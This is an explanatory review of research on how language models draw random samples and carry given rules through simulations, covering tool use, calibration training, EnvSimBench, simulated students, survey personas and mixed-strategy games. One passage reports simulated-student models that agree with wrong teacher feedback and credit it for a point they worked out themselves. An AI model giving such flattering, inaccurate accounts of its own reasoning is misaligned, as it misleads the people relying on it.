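With the tool, all six models were about as accurate as exact draws. Four called it in every decision and the other two in more than 99%, though some didn't call it in games where the prompt didn't state the odds. This is the clearest evidence that, when the odds are explicit, these models lack only a source of randomness. They understood the request and converted the numbers correctly.

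A model allowed four draws could keep drawing until it gets the answer it prefers, but the frequencies show no sign of this. At unequal odds, the three open-weight models chose the less likely letter 1,997 times, compared with about 1,998 expected from exact draws. The commercial models chose that letter slightly more often than expected, but the difference was within the range of chance.

A tool helps only if its numbers differ between calls. Gu, De and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to pick a digit. The models wrote sensible code that called Python's random functions without setting a seed, which normally gives a different result each time. But the results of independent calls matched. The researchers suspect that the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the code, set the same seed each time it started.

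A fixed seed is harmless if the manager's 10,000 runs are all part of one program, because the generator moves on to new numbers within the program. It also makes the result reproducible. But if the manager makes 10,000 separate requests, each simulating the project once, every run could get the same ten numbers, and the failure rate would then be either 0% or 100%. The code would look correct in both cases, which is one reason to log the seed along with the code.

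The researchers got better results by telling the models to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro followed this instruction, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding code. Calls made at almost the same moment can still produce biased results, because their time-based seeds are nearly the same. Gu, De and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues where the last one stopped. They didn't test this, but Foster's tool has the key property of supplying a fresh number for every call.

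### Training models to draw

A tool can't easily handle a request such as "tell me a random city", because nobody has listed the cities or stated their odds. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to improve the model's own draws. They trained 12 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution.

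They compared two kinds of training. In the first, the model learns the right probability for every next token. Suppose the model is asked for a whole number from 1 to 12 with equal odds, and each digit is a token. Four of the twelve numbers begin with 1, so the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12. After that, the model should stop, or continue with 0, 1 or 2, with probability 1/4 each. In the second, software draws many answers from the target distribution and the model trains on them as ordinary examples. The two worked about equally well with the same number of training steps, though the researchers normally gave the second about ten times as many.

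Both kinds carried over to 12 families of distributions that weren't in the training data. The error, measured by how far the sampled values would have to move to match the target, typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its original size. It stayed below the original models' error under four rewordings of the prompt. The models' answers to open-ended requests, such as naming a random animal, also became more varied. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

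Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause the collapse. It worsened sampling in the OLMo-2 comparison, but the second kind of training uses the same basic method and improved sampling. The difference was in the data, which here included many answers to each request, in the right proportions.

Reinforcement learning needs a different reward, because no single draw is right or wrong. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, start from a common method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target doesn't work, because every response gets the same reward and none is above average. They instead give each response the reward

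2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other responses with that outcome).

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 responses contains 60 A's and 4 B's. For an A, 59 of the other 63 are also A's, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94), or −0.47. For a B, 3 of the other 63 are also B's, so the reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.05), or +0.50. Training therefore makes B more likely. The researchers prove that, apart from a small bias that shrinks as the group grows, the average update reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target.

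The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. With 63 other responses, the smallest nonzero share an outcome can have among them is 1/63, or about 1.6%. If the reward depended only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare, targets of 0.1% and 1% would produce the same rewards, and the model couldn't learn the difference.

Arabi and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they asked the untrained model for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a 67.8% probability, so it was biased toward heads rather than collapsing onto the more likely side. Training lowered the figure to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. On 100 targets from unfamiliar families, the median total variation distance, minus what chance alone would produce, was still 0.38 after training. The best prompting or decoding method they tried removed only 19% of the error, which fits Misaki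 and Akiba's finding that small models struggle with such prompts.

This kind of training could also stall on a model that has collapsed completely. If all 64 responses are A, they all receive the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. Nearly every group would be all A for GPT-4o's 70/30 choice, because the model almost never answers B. Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the rare side of the coin plenty of probability, so the result may not hold for models that don't.

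## Carrying given inputs through the steps of a simulation

After each random draw, a simulation has to update its state. In the earlier building example, late foundations raise the chance of a late roof from 30% to 60%, so a model that has just drawn late foundations must use 60% for the roof. The update itself is not random, so it has one correct answer and researchers can score it exactly.

A model can understand the rule but lose track of the foundations or make an arithmetic error, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when a tiny multiplication error ruined its pseudo-random numbers. It can also ignore supplied inputs by replacing the rule with a more familiar one, for example by treating all the tasks as independent because they are in most textbook problems.

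Slips become more likely as a calculation gets longer, and they tend to differ from run to run. Using a different rule from the one given can cause an error at the first step, and it biases every run in the same direction. Suppose the foundations are late 30% of the time, and the roof is late 60% of the time when the foundations are. Both should then be late in 18% of runs. A model that uses 30% for the roof even when the foundations are late will put that figure at 9%, and extra runs won't correct the error.

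### How slips add up

Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another. The probability that a run of n steps contains no error is then 0.95^n, which is about 60% for 10 steps and about 8% for 50. For 90% of 50-step runs to be free of errors, the model would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

The effect of a mistake depends on the rule. If the model miscounts the late tasks by one, the count stays wrong for the rest of the run, but the project's outcome changes only if the true count is close to five. In a game where a player copies the opponent's last move, a wrong move in round 10 doesn't stop the player from copying correctly in round 11.

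In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) gave models stories containing 10 to 50 exchanges of goods and asked how many goods one character had at the end. Typical errors included GPT-4o sometimes failing to set a character's stock to zero after the character gave everything away. It also subtracted goods from the giver without adding them to the receiver, merged consecutive exchanges, and stopped before the last one. In related tasks, it used a variable's old value after the variable had changed. These are all failures to keep records up to date, and none requires a competing rule.

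### Familiar algorithms in place of altered ones

To detect rule replacement, one can compare a model's scores on a familiar procedure and on an altered version of about the same length. Slips should be about equally common in both, so a much lower score on the altered version suggests that the model is carrying out the familiar procedure instead.

La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, made this comparison with five well-known algorithms. They asked models for the output of code without letting them run it. They paired the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, with the Padovan sequence, which usually adds the numbers two and three places back. The code for the two is similar, but the tenth Fibonacci number is 55 and the tenth Padovan number is 9. The other altered programs sorted a list in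 descending instead of ascending order, added even numbers and subtracted odd ones instead of adding them all, tested whether the number after the input was prime, and summed only the even numbers in a Collatz sequence. The researchers also removed function names that could have revealed the algorithm.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the standard algorithms and much less accurate on the altered ones. Telling the models to work through the program line by line and report its state after each iteration nearly always helped, but only a little. The comparison is imperfect because alternating between addition and subtraction leaves more room for error than plain addition. But accuracy dropped across the set, and some of the changes, such as reversing the sort order, add no work.

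A model can also skip the procedure and still get the right answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked to carry out sorting algorithms on lists of up to 40 numbers, it traced the steps for shorter lists. For the longest ones, it wrote far less and just gave the sorted list, often correctly. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". Every sorting algorithm produces the same sorted list, so the shortcut does no harm if the user needs only the list, but it would fail if the user wanted to know how many swaps the algorithm made.

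The 2025 paper repeats the test of altered algorithms on the same three models, so its results don't cover newer ones. Later benchmarks change the rules more systematically. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), whose title gives its conclusion, supplies the formal rules of a small C-like language with each program, then swaps the meanings of the language's keywords or obscures them. If plus and minus traded meanings, for example, 7 + 2 would be 5, and a model that answered 9 would be using ordinary arithmetic instead of the supplied rule. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) applies the same changes to the task of predicting the code a program returns when it ends.

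Models released in 2026 still replace rules. The clearest examples come from EnvSimBench, where the prompt contains the correct rule.

### Predicting how software changes its records

EnvSimBench, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether language models can stand in for software such as booking and fund management systems. Developers want simulated software for training AI agents because building the real software is expensive. The benchmark has 400 samples from 167 simulated software environments. In each sample, the model receives the current records, a command and its code, and must give the software's message and every change to the records.

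Each sample starts from the correct records, so an error in one can't carry over to the next. A prediction of the records counts as correct only if it matches exactly. Liu and colleagues tested seven models and also built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table shows how often five of the models predicted the records correctly in the larger set.

| Changes to the records | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 |
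|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 81% | 65% | 71% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 0% | 23% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 2% |

The models almost always recognised when nothing should change, but they rarely got every change right when there were five. Part of the reason is that errors compound within a single step, because every change has to be right. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 65% chance of getting each change right, it would succeed on 42% of samples with two changes, 12% with five and 5% with seven. Its actual success rate was somewhat lower than this with two and five changes, and much higher with seven.

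The exception at seven reflects the kind of changes involved. In the original set, one command blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar. All six models that Liu and colleagues list for this sample predicted the changes correctly, because all ten follow one pattern. A command to verify a one-time password made only five changes, but they affected different parts of the records, and every model failed, with GPT-5.4 predicting no changes.

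That command also shows why the scores are too harsh. One of the five changes was a timestamp taken from the computer's clock, which no model could have known. Values of this kind appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on samples with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of the errors. GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 samples in this group, and 28% of those failures involved such a value. With those failures excluded, it still failed about three-quarters of the remaining samples.

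Reasoning made little difference for most of the models. On samples in the original set where the records should change, the seven models scored 10 to 23% without it and 19 to 25% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 10% to 19%. Specialised training helped with small updates. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples. It predicted the records correctly in 58% of samples with one or two changes, compared with 50% for the best of the seven larger models, but its accuracy fell to 2% on samples with five changes.

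In the checked cases, models invented rules. One command added three wildlife observations made about 11.6 days apart, and the software accepted all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that it would reject them as duplicates recorded within one minute of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted a rejection for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. Real databases often have checks like these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 correctly predicted that the software would accept the observations, but filled in the wrong observers and times.

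Models also invented values and records. When a command returned a piece of equipment, four models gave it the same plausible status, which appeared nowhere in the code. Given a command to analyze one stock, Toyota, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the results correctly but added a complete analysis of Sony, with averages, a trend and a confidence score.

Two other models also contradicted the record of the unfinished task that DeepSeek-V3.2 called already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that the command would fail because the task depended on something unfinished, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the software would not find the task. The command was valid, but each of the three models gave a different reason for refusing it. The prompt contained both the record and the code, so none of them had to remember anything from an earlier step.

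Other errors look more like slips. When a command should have both changed existing entries and created new ones, the models left out new entries in 68 to 79% of their failures on samples with three or more changes. The cases show that current models replace rules with invented ones, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many failures this caused, so it's unclear whether it is the main cause of the low scores.

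Many of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each predicted the correct message in at least half of their failures with three or more changes. An agent would read that its command had succeeded, but the simulated records would not match what the software would have stored. Any later step that used those records would start from the wrong state.

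### Right frequencies from the wrong rule

EnvSimBench gives the model the rule, whereas *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can infer a rule from past behaviour and then keep following it. The behaviour came from rock-paper-scissors games between two simulated players. Some players chose each move independently with fixed probabilities, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Others were Markov players, whose next move depends on recent moves. The simplest Markov players copied the opponent's last move, played the move that would have beaten it, or played the move that would have lost to it.

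The prompt described all the possible players, and the models had to say which two were playing. All seven model configurations were less accurate on Markov players than on independent ones, and the difference was statistically significant for all but GPT-5. As the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, accuracy fell for every model on independent players and for nearly every model on Markov players. A simple program that compared how well each possible player fitted the moves was always right, so the records did contain enough information to identify the players.

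Four of the configurations also had to continue a game for another 1,000 rounds. A continuation can have the right share of each move and still follow the wrong rule. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who copies the opponent's last move will have the same frequencies in the long run as one who draws moves independently with those probabilities. But the independent player will match the opponent's last move in only 37.5% of rounds (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²).

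Models often came close to the right move frequencies even when they inferred the wrong strategy. Among 282 cases with a wrong inference, 41.8% of the continuations were within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the right frequencies, and 62.1% were within 0.10. A researcher who checked only the frequencies would have accepted many of these continuations.

A simulation of the manager's project can go wrong in the same way. The roof's chance of being late depends on whether the foundations are late, and overall it should be late in 39% of runs. If a model instead made the roof late in 39% of runs regardless of the foundations, each task would still be late as often as it should be. But both would be late in only about 12% of runs instead of 18%, so the simulation would understate the risk of the two delays occurring together.

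Wang and colleagues compared two conditions to find out whether models failed to apply the rule or failed to keep applying it. In free running, a model generated the whole continuation, and its own earlier moves became the history for later ones. With correction at each step, known as teacher forcing, the model received the true history and predicted only the next move, so earlier errors could not carry over. The table shows how often the models predicted the right move with correction. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

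| Model | Cases where the model identified the player | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini often failed even when given a correct history, so accumulated errors can't be the main reason for their poor continuations. DeepSeek Chat named the right rule but still got a third of the next moves wrong. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 did well with correction, which suggests that some of their mistakes without it came from having to sustain the rule over many rounds.

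DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner are the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning off and on, so reasoning made a large difference here, unlike in EnvSimBench. This may be because each move in this game depends on one earlier move and a short rule, while a software command can change many unrelated fields.

In free running, the stronger models followed the rule slightly less well after the early rounds and then levelled off, while the weaker models stayed at roughly the same low level throughout. Accuracy therefore didn't decay as the simple compounding calculation might suggest. This makes sense for rules that look back only one round, since a model can make a mistake and then respond correctly to the move that follows. A longer game is still less likely to be free of errors, even if the chance of getting each move right doesn't fall.

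Rules that went back two rounds were harder to follow. Wang and colleagues tested them only on DeepSeek Reasoner, the strongest model in their earlier experiments. It still identified the players well, and most of its moves were consistent with the rule, but it less often completed a block of 100 rounds without a mistake. Adding the player's own previous move to the rule did not hurt its performance. The length of the history seems to have mattered more than the number of players the model had to track.

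### Simulated students who solve the problem

Sometimes a model must follow a mistaken rule, such as a student's misconception. Teachers and AI tutors can practise on simulated students, but the practice is useful only if the simulated student keeps the misconception until someone addresses it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, May 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models of 4 to 120 billion parameters.

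A student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 63 for 82 − 25, because 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 2 is 3. The researchers gave a model the problem and the wrong answer, and told it that it was a student who believed the answer was correct. The model then received one of three comments from a teacher. Targeted feedback addressed the student's misconception, here the failure to borrow from the tens. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics. Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

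A faithful student should move to the correct answer mainly after targeted feedback. The study's measure, the Selective Flip Score, is

F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of responses that give the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who changed the answer every time after targeted feedback and never otherwise would score 1. One who responded to all three in the same way would score 0. The table gives results for five of the models on the arithmetic problems.

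| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective Flip Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves almost as often when the teacher's diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. Asking them to consider whether the feedback matched their approach to the problem raised the score to at most 0.14. Results were similar on a second dataset, based on multiple-choice questions.

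In one example, the problem had no solution because it set an absolute value equal to a negative number. The teacher's misaligned comment was about how to treat the expression inside the bars. The reasoning version of Qwen3 80B replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, a point the teacher hadn't made. It had solved the problem from its own knowledge but credited the feedback.

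This also explains why the more capable models scored worse. A model that can solve the problem gives the right answer after any hint that something is wrong, while a weaker model sometimes needs the targeted explanation. The more capable model isn't always the larger one. The small Qwen3 4B corrected itself more often than Llama 3.3 70B and scored lower.

However, part of the relationship follows from how the score is calculated. Do and colleagues measured capability by the rate of correct answers after generic feedback, and the score subtracts half of that rate. A model that is right 94% of the time after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback can't score above 0.065, even if it is always right after targeted feedback. The example of the absolute value is better evidence for their explanation because it doesn't depend on the formula.

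The models might also be more faithful with clearer instructions. The prompt gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to guess the rule they were supposed to follow. In a separate test, the models first explained how they had reached the wrong answer. Several of the stronger ones gave explanations that fitted the misconception well but still dropped it after any feedback.

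Training can change this. Do and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples in which students accepted targeted feedback and otherwise kept their answer, asked questions or expressed confusion. Qwen3 4B's score on the arithmetic problems rose by 0.555, mainly because it stopped correcting itself after misaligned and generic feedback. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the multiple-choice problems rose by only 0.09. Reinforcement learning that rewarded selective changes brought further improvements.

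### Unusual parameters in larger models

None of these tests resembles the simulations that planners run for epidemics or economies, in which a few parameters determine what happens over many steps. The closest is another experiment by Wang and colleagues. They generated sequences of the letters A, B and C in which each letter's probabilities depended on the one, two, four or eight letters before it. The models had to continue each sequence. In one version, the prompt also included the table of probabilities, so the models didn't have to infer it.

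When the next letter depended on one to four previous letters, the continuations often showed that the models were using the history. When it depended on eight, most models did much worse. Supplying the table didn't reliably help, even though a sequence of 2,048 letters can show only some of the 6,561 (3^8) possible eight-letter histories in a three-letter alphabet. A simple program that counted which letters had followed each history, and used shorter histories when it had no match, came closer to the true probabilities than any of the models.

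This experiment combines several difficulties. The model has to keep track of the last eight letters, find the matching entry in a large table, and draw a letter with the stated odds, which models do badly even when that is the whole task. The experiment also provides little evidence about rule replacement, because strings of A, B and C don't suggest a familiar rule the way a bug in subtraction or a task-management system does.

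Research that uses language models to simulate epidemics often leaves the calculation to ordinary software. In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026), language models make the simulated people's decisions, while the simulation software holds the disease parameters, such as a 7% chance of infection per contact. The agents in *EpidemIQs* (2025) choose an epidemic model, its parameters and the Python libraries to run it. Neither design tests how well a language model would calculate the spread of a disease without such software.

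A direct test would use parameters that lead to an unfamiliar result. Suppose each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, and an outbreak starts with 100 cases. The next generation has 80 cases, the one after that 64, and the tenth about 11. A model that made a small arithmetic error might report 13 cases in the tenth generation, while one that relied on epidemics in its training data might describe a wave that grows, peaks and declines. None of these studies ran such a test for an epidemic or an economy, so they can't show how often a model would use the supplied figure.

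## Effects on surveys, games and agents that rely on random choices

Many uses of a language model need only one random choice at a time, with no state to update, but they still go wrong if the model keeps returning its most likely answer. In a simulated survey, this hides disagreement between people. In a game or a security patrol, it lets an opponent predict what the model will do.

### Simulated survey respondents

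Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer a question as that person would, and repeat this with many personas. The pooled answers are meant to show how opinion divides in the population.

Jang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o on 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each question had five possible answers on a scale. They used 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party taken from Pew's data. Every persona answered every question once.

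They also repeated 100 of the persona-question pairs 50 times each. In 57 pairs the answer was the same every time, and in 80 pairs one answer came up in more than 90% of the calls. A persona's six attributes describe a large group whose members disagree, and the method relies on the model to draw one member of that group. Such consistent answers would be reasonable if a persona instead stood for one individual, since most people would repeat their answer if asked again.

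The pooled answers had a mean total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once per question how the public's answers divide, the distance was 0.22. The model again described a distribution better than it drew from it, this time measured against real people's answers. Personas copied from the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48, so a poor mix of personas doesn't explain the gap. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either, because even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the pooled personas were further off than its descriptions, at 0.49 against 0.34.

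The error on a single question can be large. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built personas from Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey and had models predict their votes in a past national election from their values. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but the personas gave it 88.0%.

The survey leaves out much of what decides a vote, such as identity and the appeal of particular candidates, so supporters of rival parties can have the same profile. If 45% of the people with a certain profile support the largest party, a model that draws each person's vote at random in the right proportions would give that party about 45% of their votes, while a model that picks the most likely party for each person would give it all of them.

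### Varying the wording

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona, for example because the simulated people later act on their opinions. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt without adding calls. Each call uses one of 36 versions, which combine four orders of the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three ways of placing the persona in the prompt. The mean distance from Pew's results fell by 21% for GPT-4o and by more for three smaller models.

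| Model | Fixed wording | Varied wording | Direct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

In a test on 13 of the questions, the order of the options and the phrasing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words produced 13% of it.

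A smaller distance between a model's answers and the public's doesn't show that the model is sampling faithfully. Suppose people divide 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% over five answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer is at a distance of 0.60 from them, while a program that ignores the question and picks one of the five at random is at a distance of only 0.30. Almost any added variation therefore brings a model that always gives the same answer closer to the public.

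Further checks by Jang and colleagues suggest that their variation is better than noise. They compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the real gap on 25 questions. With varied wording, the gaps pointed in the same direction on 19 questions, up from 16. On two of the smaller models, the pooled answers also moved towards the model's own description of public opinion and ended up closer to it than to an even split.

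Even so, they describe the method as a way to make each call return a different fixed answer. The randomness comes from the software that picks the version of the prompt, and how often each answer appears depends on how many of the 36 versions favour it. Those counts are not tied to the share of people who hold each opinion, so a different set of phrasings could give different results. On eight questions with two options, varying the wording increased Qwen2.5 7B's distance from Pew's results from 0.15 to 0.22.

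### A game that requires mixing

In the survey and in the earlier tests, the target distribution comes from the public or from the prompt. In a game, the player has to work it out, and it depends on the opponent's incentives. Foster tested this with asymmetric matching pennies, in which one player, Row, picks Top or Bottom while the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. These are the payoffs in one version of the game:

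| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

The $800 prize makes Top look attractive, but in equilibrium Row should still play Top only half the time. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's expected earnings are

Left: 100p + 200(1 − p) = 200 − 100p

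Right: 200p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 100p.

The two formulas are equal only when p is one half. If Row plays Top more often than that, Column does better by always playing Right, and Top then earns Row just $100. Row's prizes appear in neither formula, so raising the $800 leaves Row's odds unchanged. It does change Column's odds, because Column has to make Row indifferent between Top and Bottom, which here means playing Left one time in eight.

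Foster's prompt listed the payoffs, labelled the moves with neutral letters and described a single game against another participant, but did not tell the models to randomise. With reasoning on, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of their replies when Row's largest prize was eight times the base prize, as in the table. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, 96% of human subjects chose Top.

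A Column player who expected this would always play Right and earn nearly $200 a game, instead of the $150 expected in equilibrium. Row's average earnings would fall from $187.50 to about $100.

Choosing Top is reasonable against an opponent who picks Left and Right equally often, because it earns $450 on average and Bottom earns $150. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's two assumptions about its opponent can't both be right. As Row, it usually chose Top because it expected Column to play Left often enough. As Column, it never played Left at the two larger prize levels because it expected Row to try for the big prize.

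Other models calculated the right odds but didn't use them to choose a move. Foster read a random sample of replies, including 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. In all 28, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single move. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that the equilibrium amounted to flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

Yang and Zhang found that a business setting made models less likely to look for an equilibrium. In their game, a startup chooses between a luxury and an affordable product, and a larger rival tries to drive it out of business by making the same choice. The startup earns $10 million if it alone picks luxury, $15 million if it alone picks affordable, and nothing if the choices match. Picking luxury 60% of the time earns an average of $6 million whatever the rival does, since 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6. In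 one reply quoted in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect "affordable" and so chose luxury, which would earn nothing if the rival anticipated that reasoning.

### Declining a random number tool

Foster also offered the six models the random number tool that had nearly eliminated their errors when the prompt stated the odds. In the game, the models had to choose the odds themselves and decide whether to use the tool. To measure how far an opponent could exploit them, Foster found the opponent's best fixed move against half of the replies to each prompt, then calculated what that move would earn against the other half. The table shows how often the models used the tool at the two larger prize levels. It also shows how much more the opponent earned than it would at equilibrium, averaged across all versions of the game.

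| Model | Used the tool, larger prizes | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma 4 seems to have used the tool to break ties. At the smallest prize level, the game is symmetric, so neither move looks better. Without the tool, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever move came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies at that level. When it had the tool, it drew a number in 98% of its decisions there. At the larger prizes, where Top looked better, it almost never used the tool.

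Nemotron used the tool to draw a number in nearly every decision but was still the easiest model to exploit, partly because it used the wrong odds. When it played Column at the largest prize, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

For the last four models in the table, the opponent's gain was clearly above zero. GPT-6 Luna's figure is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, but it comes from a quarter as many replies and could be due to chance. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to equilibrium play in every version of the game.

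Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. Without the tool, two copies of GPT-6 Luna playing Row at the largest prize would make the same move 95% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium. An opponent who learned the pattern from one user's agent could therefore exploit it when playing another's.

The results of a large tournament seem to conflict with this. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches of newly generated card games with betting. They calculated exact equilibria for 27 games, and the frontier models broke even against equilibrium play. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which an opponent could exploit in Foster's game, finished third overall.

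The results are compatible, because an opponent that sticks to its equilibrium strategy doesn't punish predictable play. In Foster's game, if Column plays Left exactly one time in eight, Row averages $187.50 from either move, so a Row player who always chose Top would break even too. Predictability hurts a player when an opponent can observe it and respond. The tournament's matches between models left little chance to learn an opponent's habits, because each match was a single deal and the players had no memory of earlier ones.

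### Inspections, exams and gene reads

Gu, De and colleagues tested a case in which an attacker can do exactly that. A security agent inspects one of four servers on each request. An attacker who has watched the agent picks one server to attack, and succeeds unless the agent inspects that server. The attacker's best choice is the server that the agent inspects least, so its chance of success is

1 − (the smallest of the four inspection probabilities).

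If the agent inspects all four servers equally often, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, and no other strategy does better for the agent. The prompt told the models to choose each server with equal probability to avoid exploitation. Their choices would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These figures assume that the attacker knows the agent's habits. An attacker who picked a server at random would succeed 75% of the time whatever the agent did. An agent that inspected the servers equally often but in strict rotation would still be vulnerable, because an attacker who noticed the pattern would succeed every time.

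When a language model writes a multiple-choice test, a bias in where it places the correct answers can let test-takers beat chance without knowing the subject. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, and told them to place the correct answer at A, B, C or D at random with equal probability. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of the questions and at A in 4.5%. A student who knew no medicine and always answered C would score about 55% instead of 25%. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8% of its questions and rarely at D. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to uniform but still put 36.8% of the answers at C and 16.9% at A. A program can easily fix this by shuffling the options after the model has written them.

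A model's choices also bias the result in tasks where nobody is trying to exploit the model. Yang and Zhang used an example from gene sequencing. Laboratories estimate how active each gene is by counting the short pieces of genetic sequence, called reads, that match it, but some reads match two similar genes equally well. Yang and Zhang told the models that 1,000 reads had matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and asked them to assign one ambiguous read so that the final counts would reflect the genes' true activity. The best policy is to choose A 40% of the time. All five models tested worked out this policy, then chose B almost every time.

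If there were 1,000 ambiguous reads, a model that drew at random as instructed would assign about 400 to A and 600 to B. The totals would be 1,400 and 2,100, and B would still look 1.5 times as active as A. A model that always chose B would leave the totals at 1,000 and 2,500, so B would look 2.5 times as active. A larger number of ambiguous reads would make the error worse.

### When a description is enough

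The gene counts don't need random choices. A program could add 0.4 of each ambiguous read to A and 0.6 to B, which gives the right totals without chance variation. Other tasks in which the user needs only an average or a set of shares don't need random choices either. In Jang and colleagues' test, a direct description gave a more accurate population estimate than pooled personas did, and it took one call per question instead of 100.

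In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each persona gives a probability for every answer, and a program averages these probabilities over the personas. Differences between the personas still affect the estimate, but no persona has to choose a single answer.

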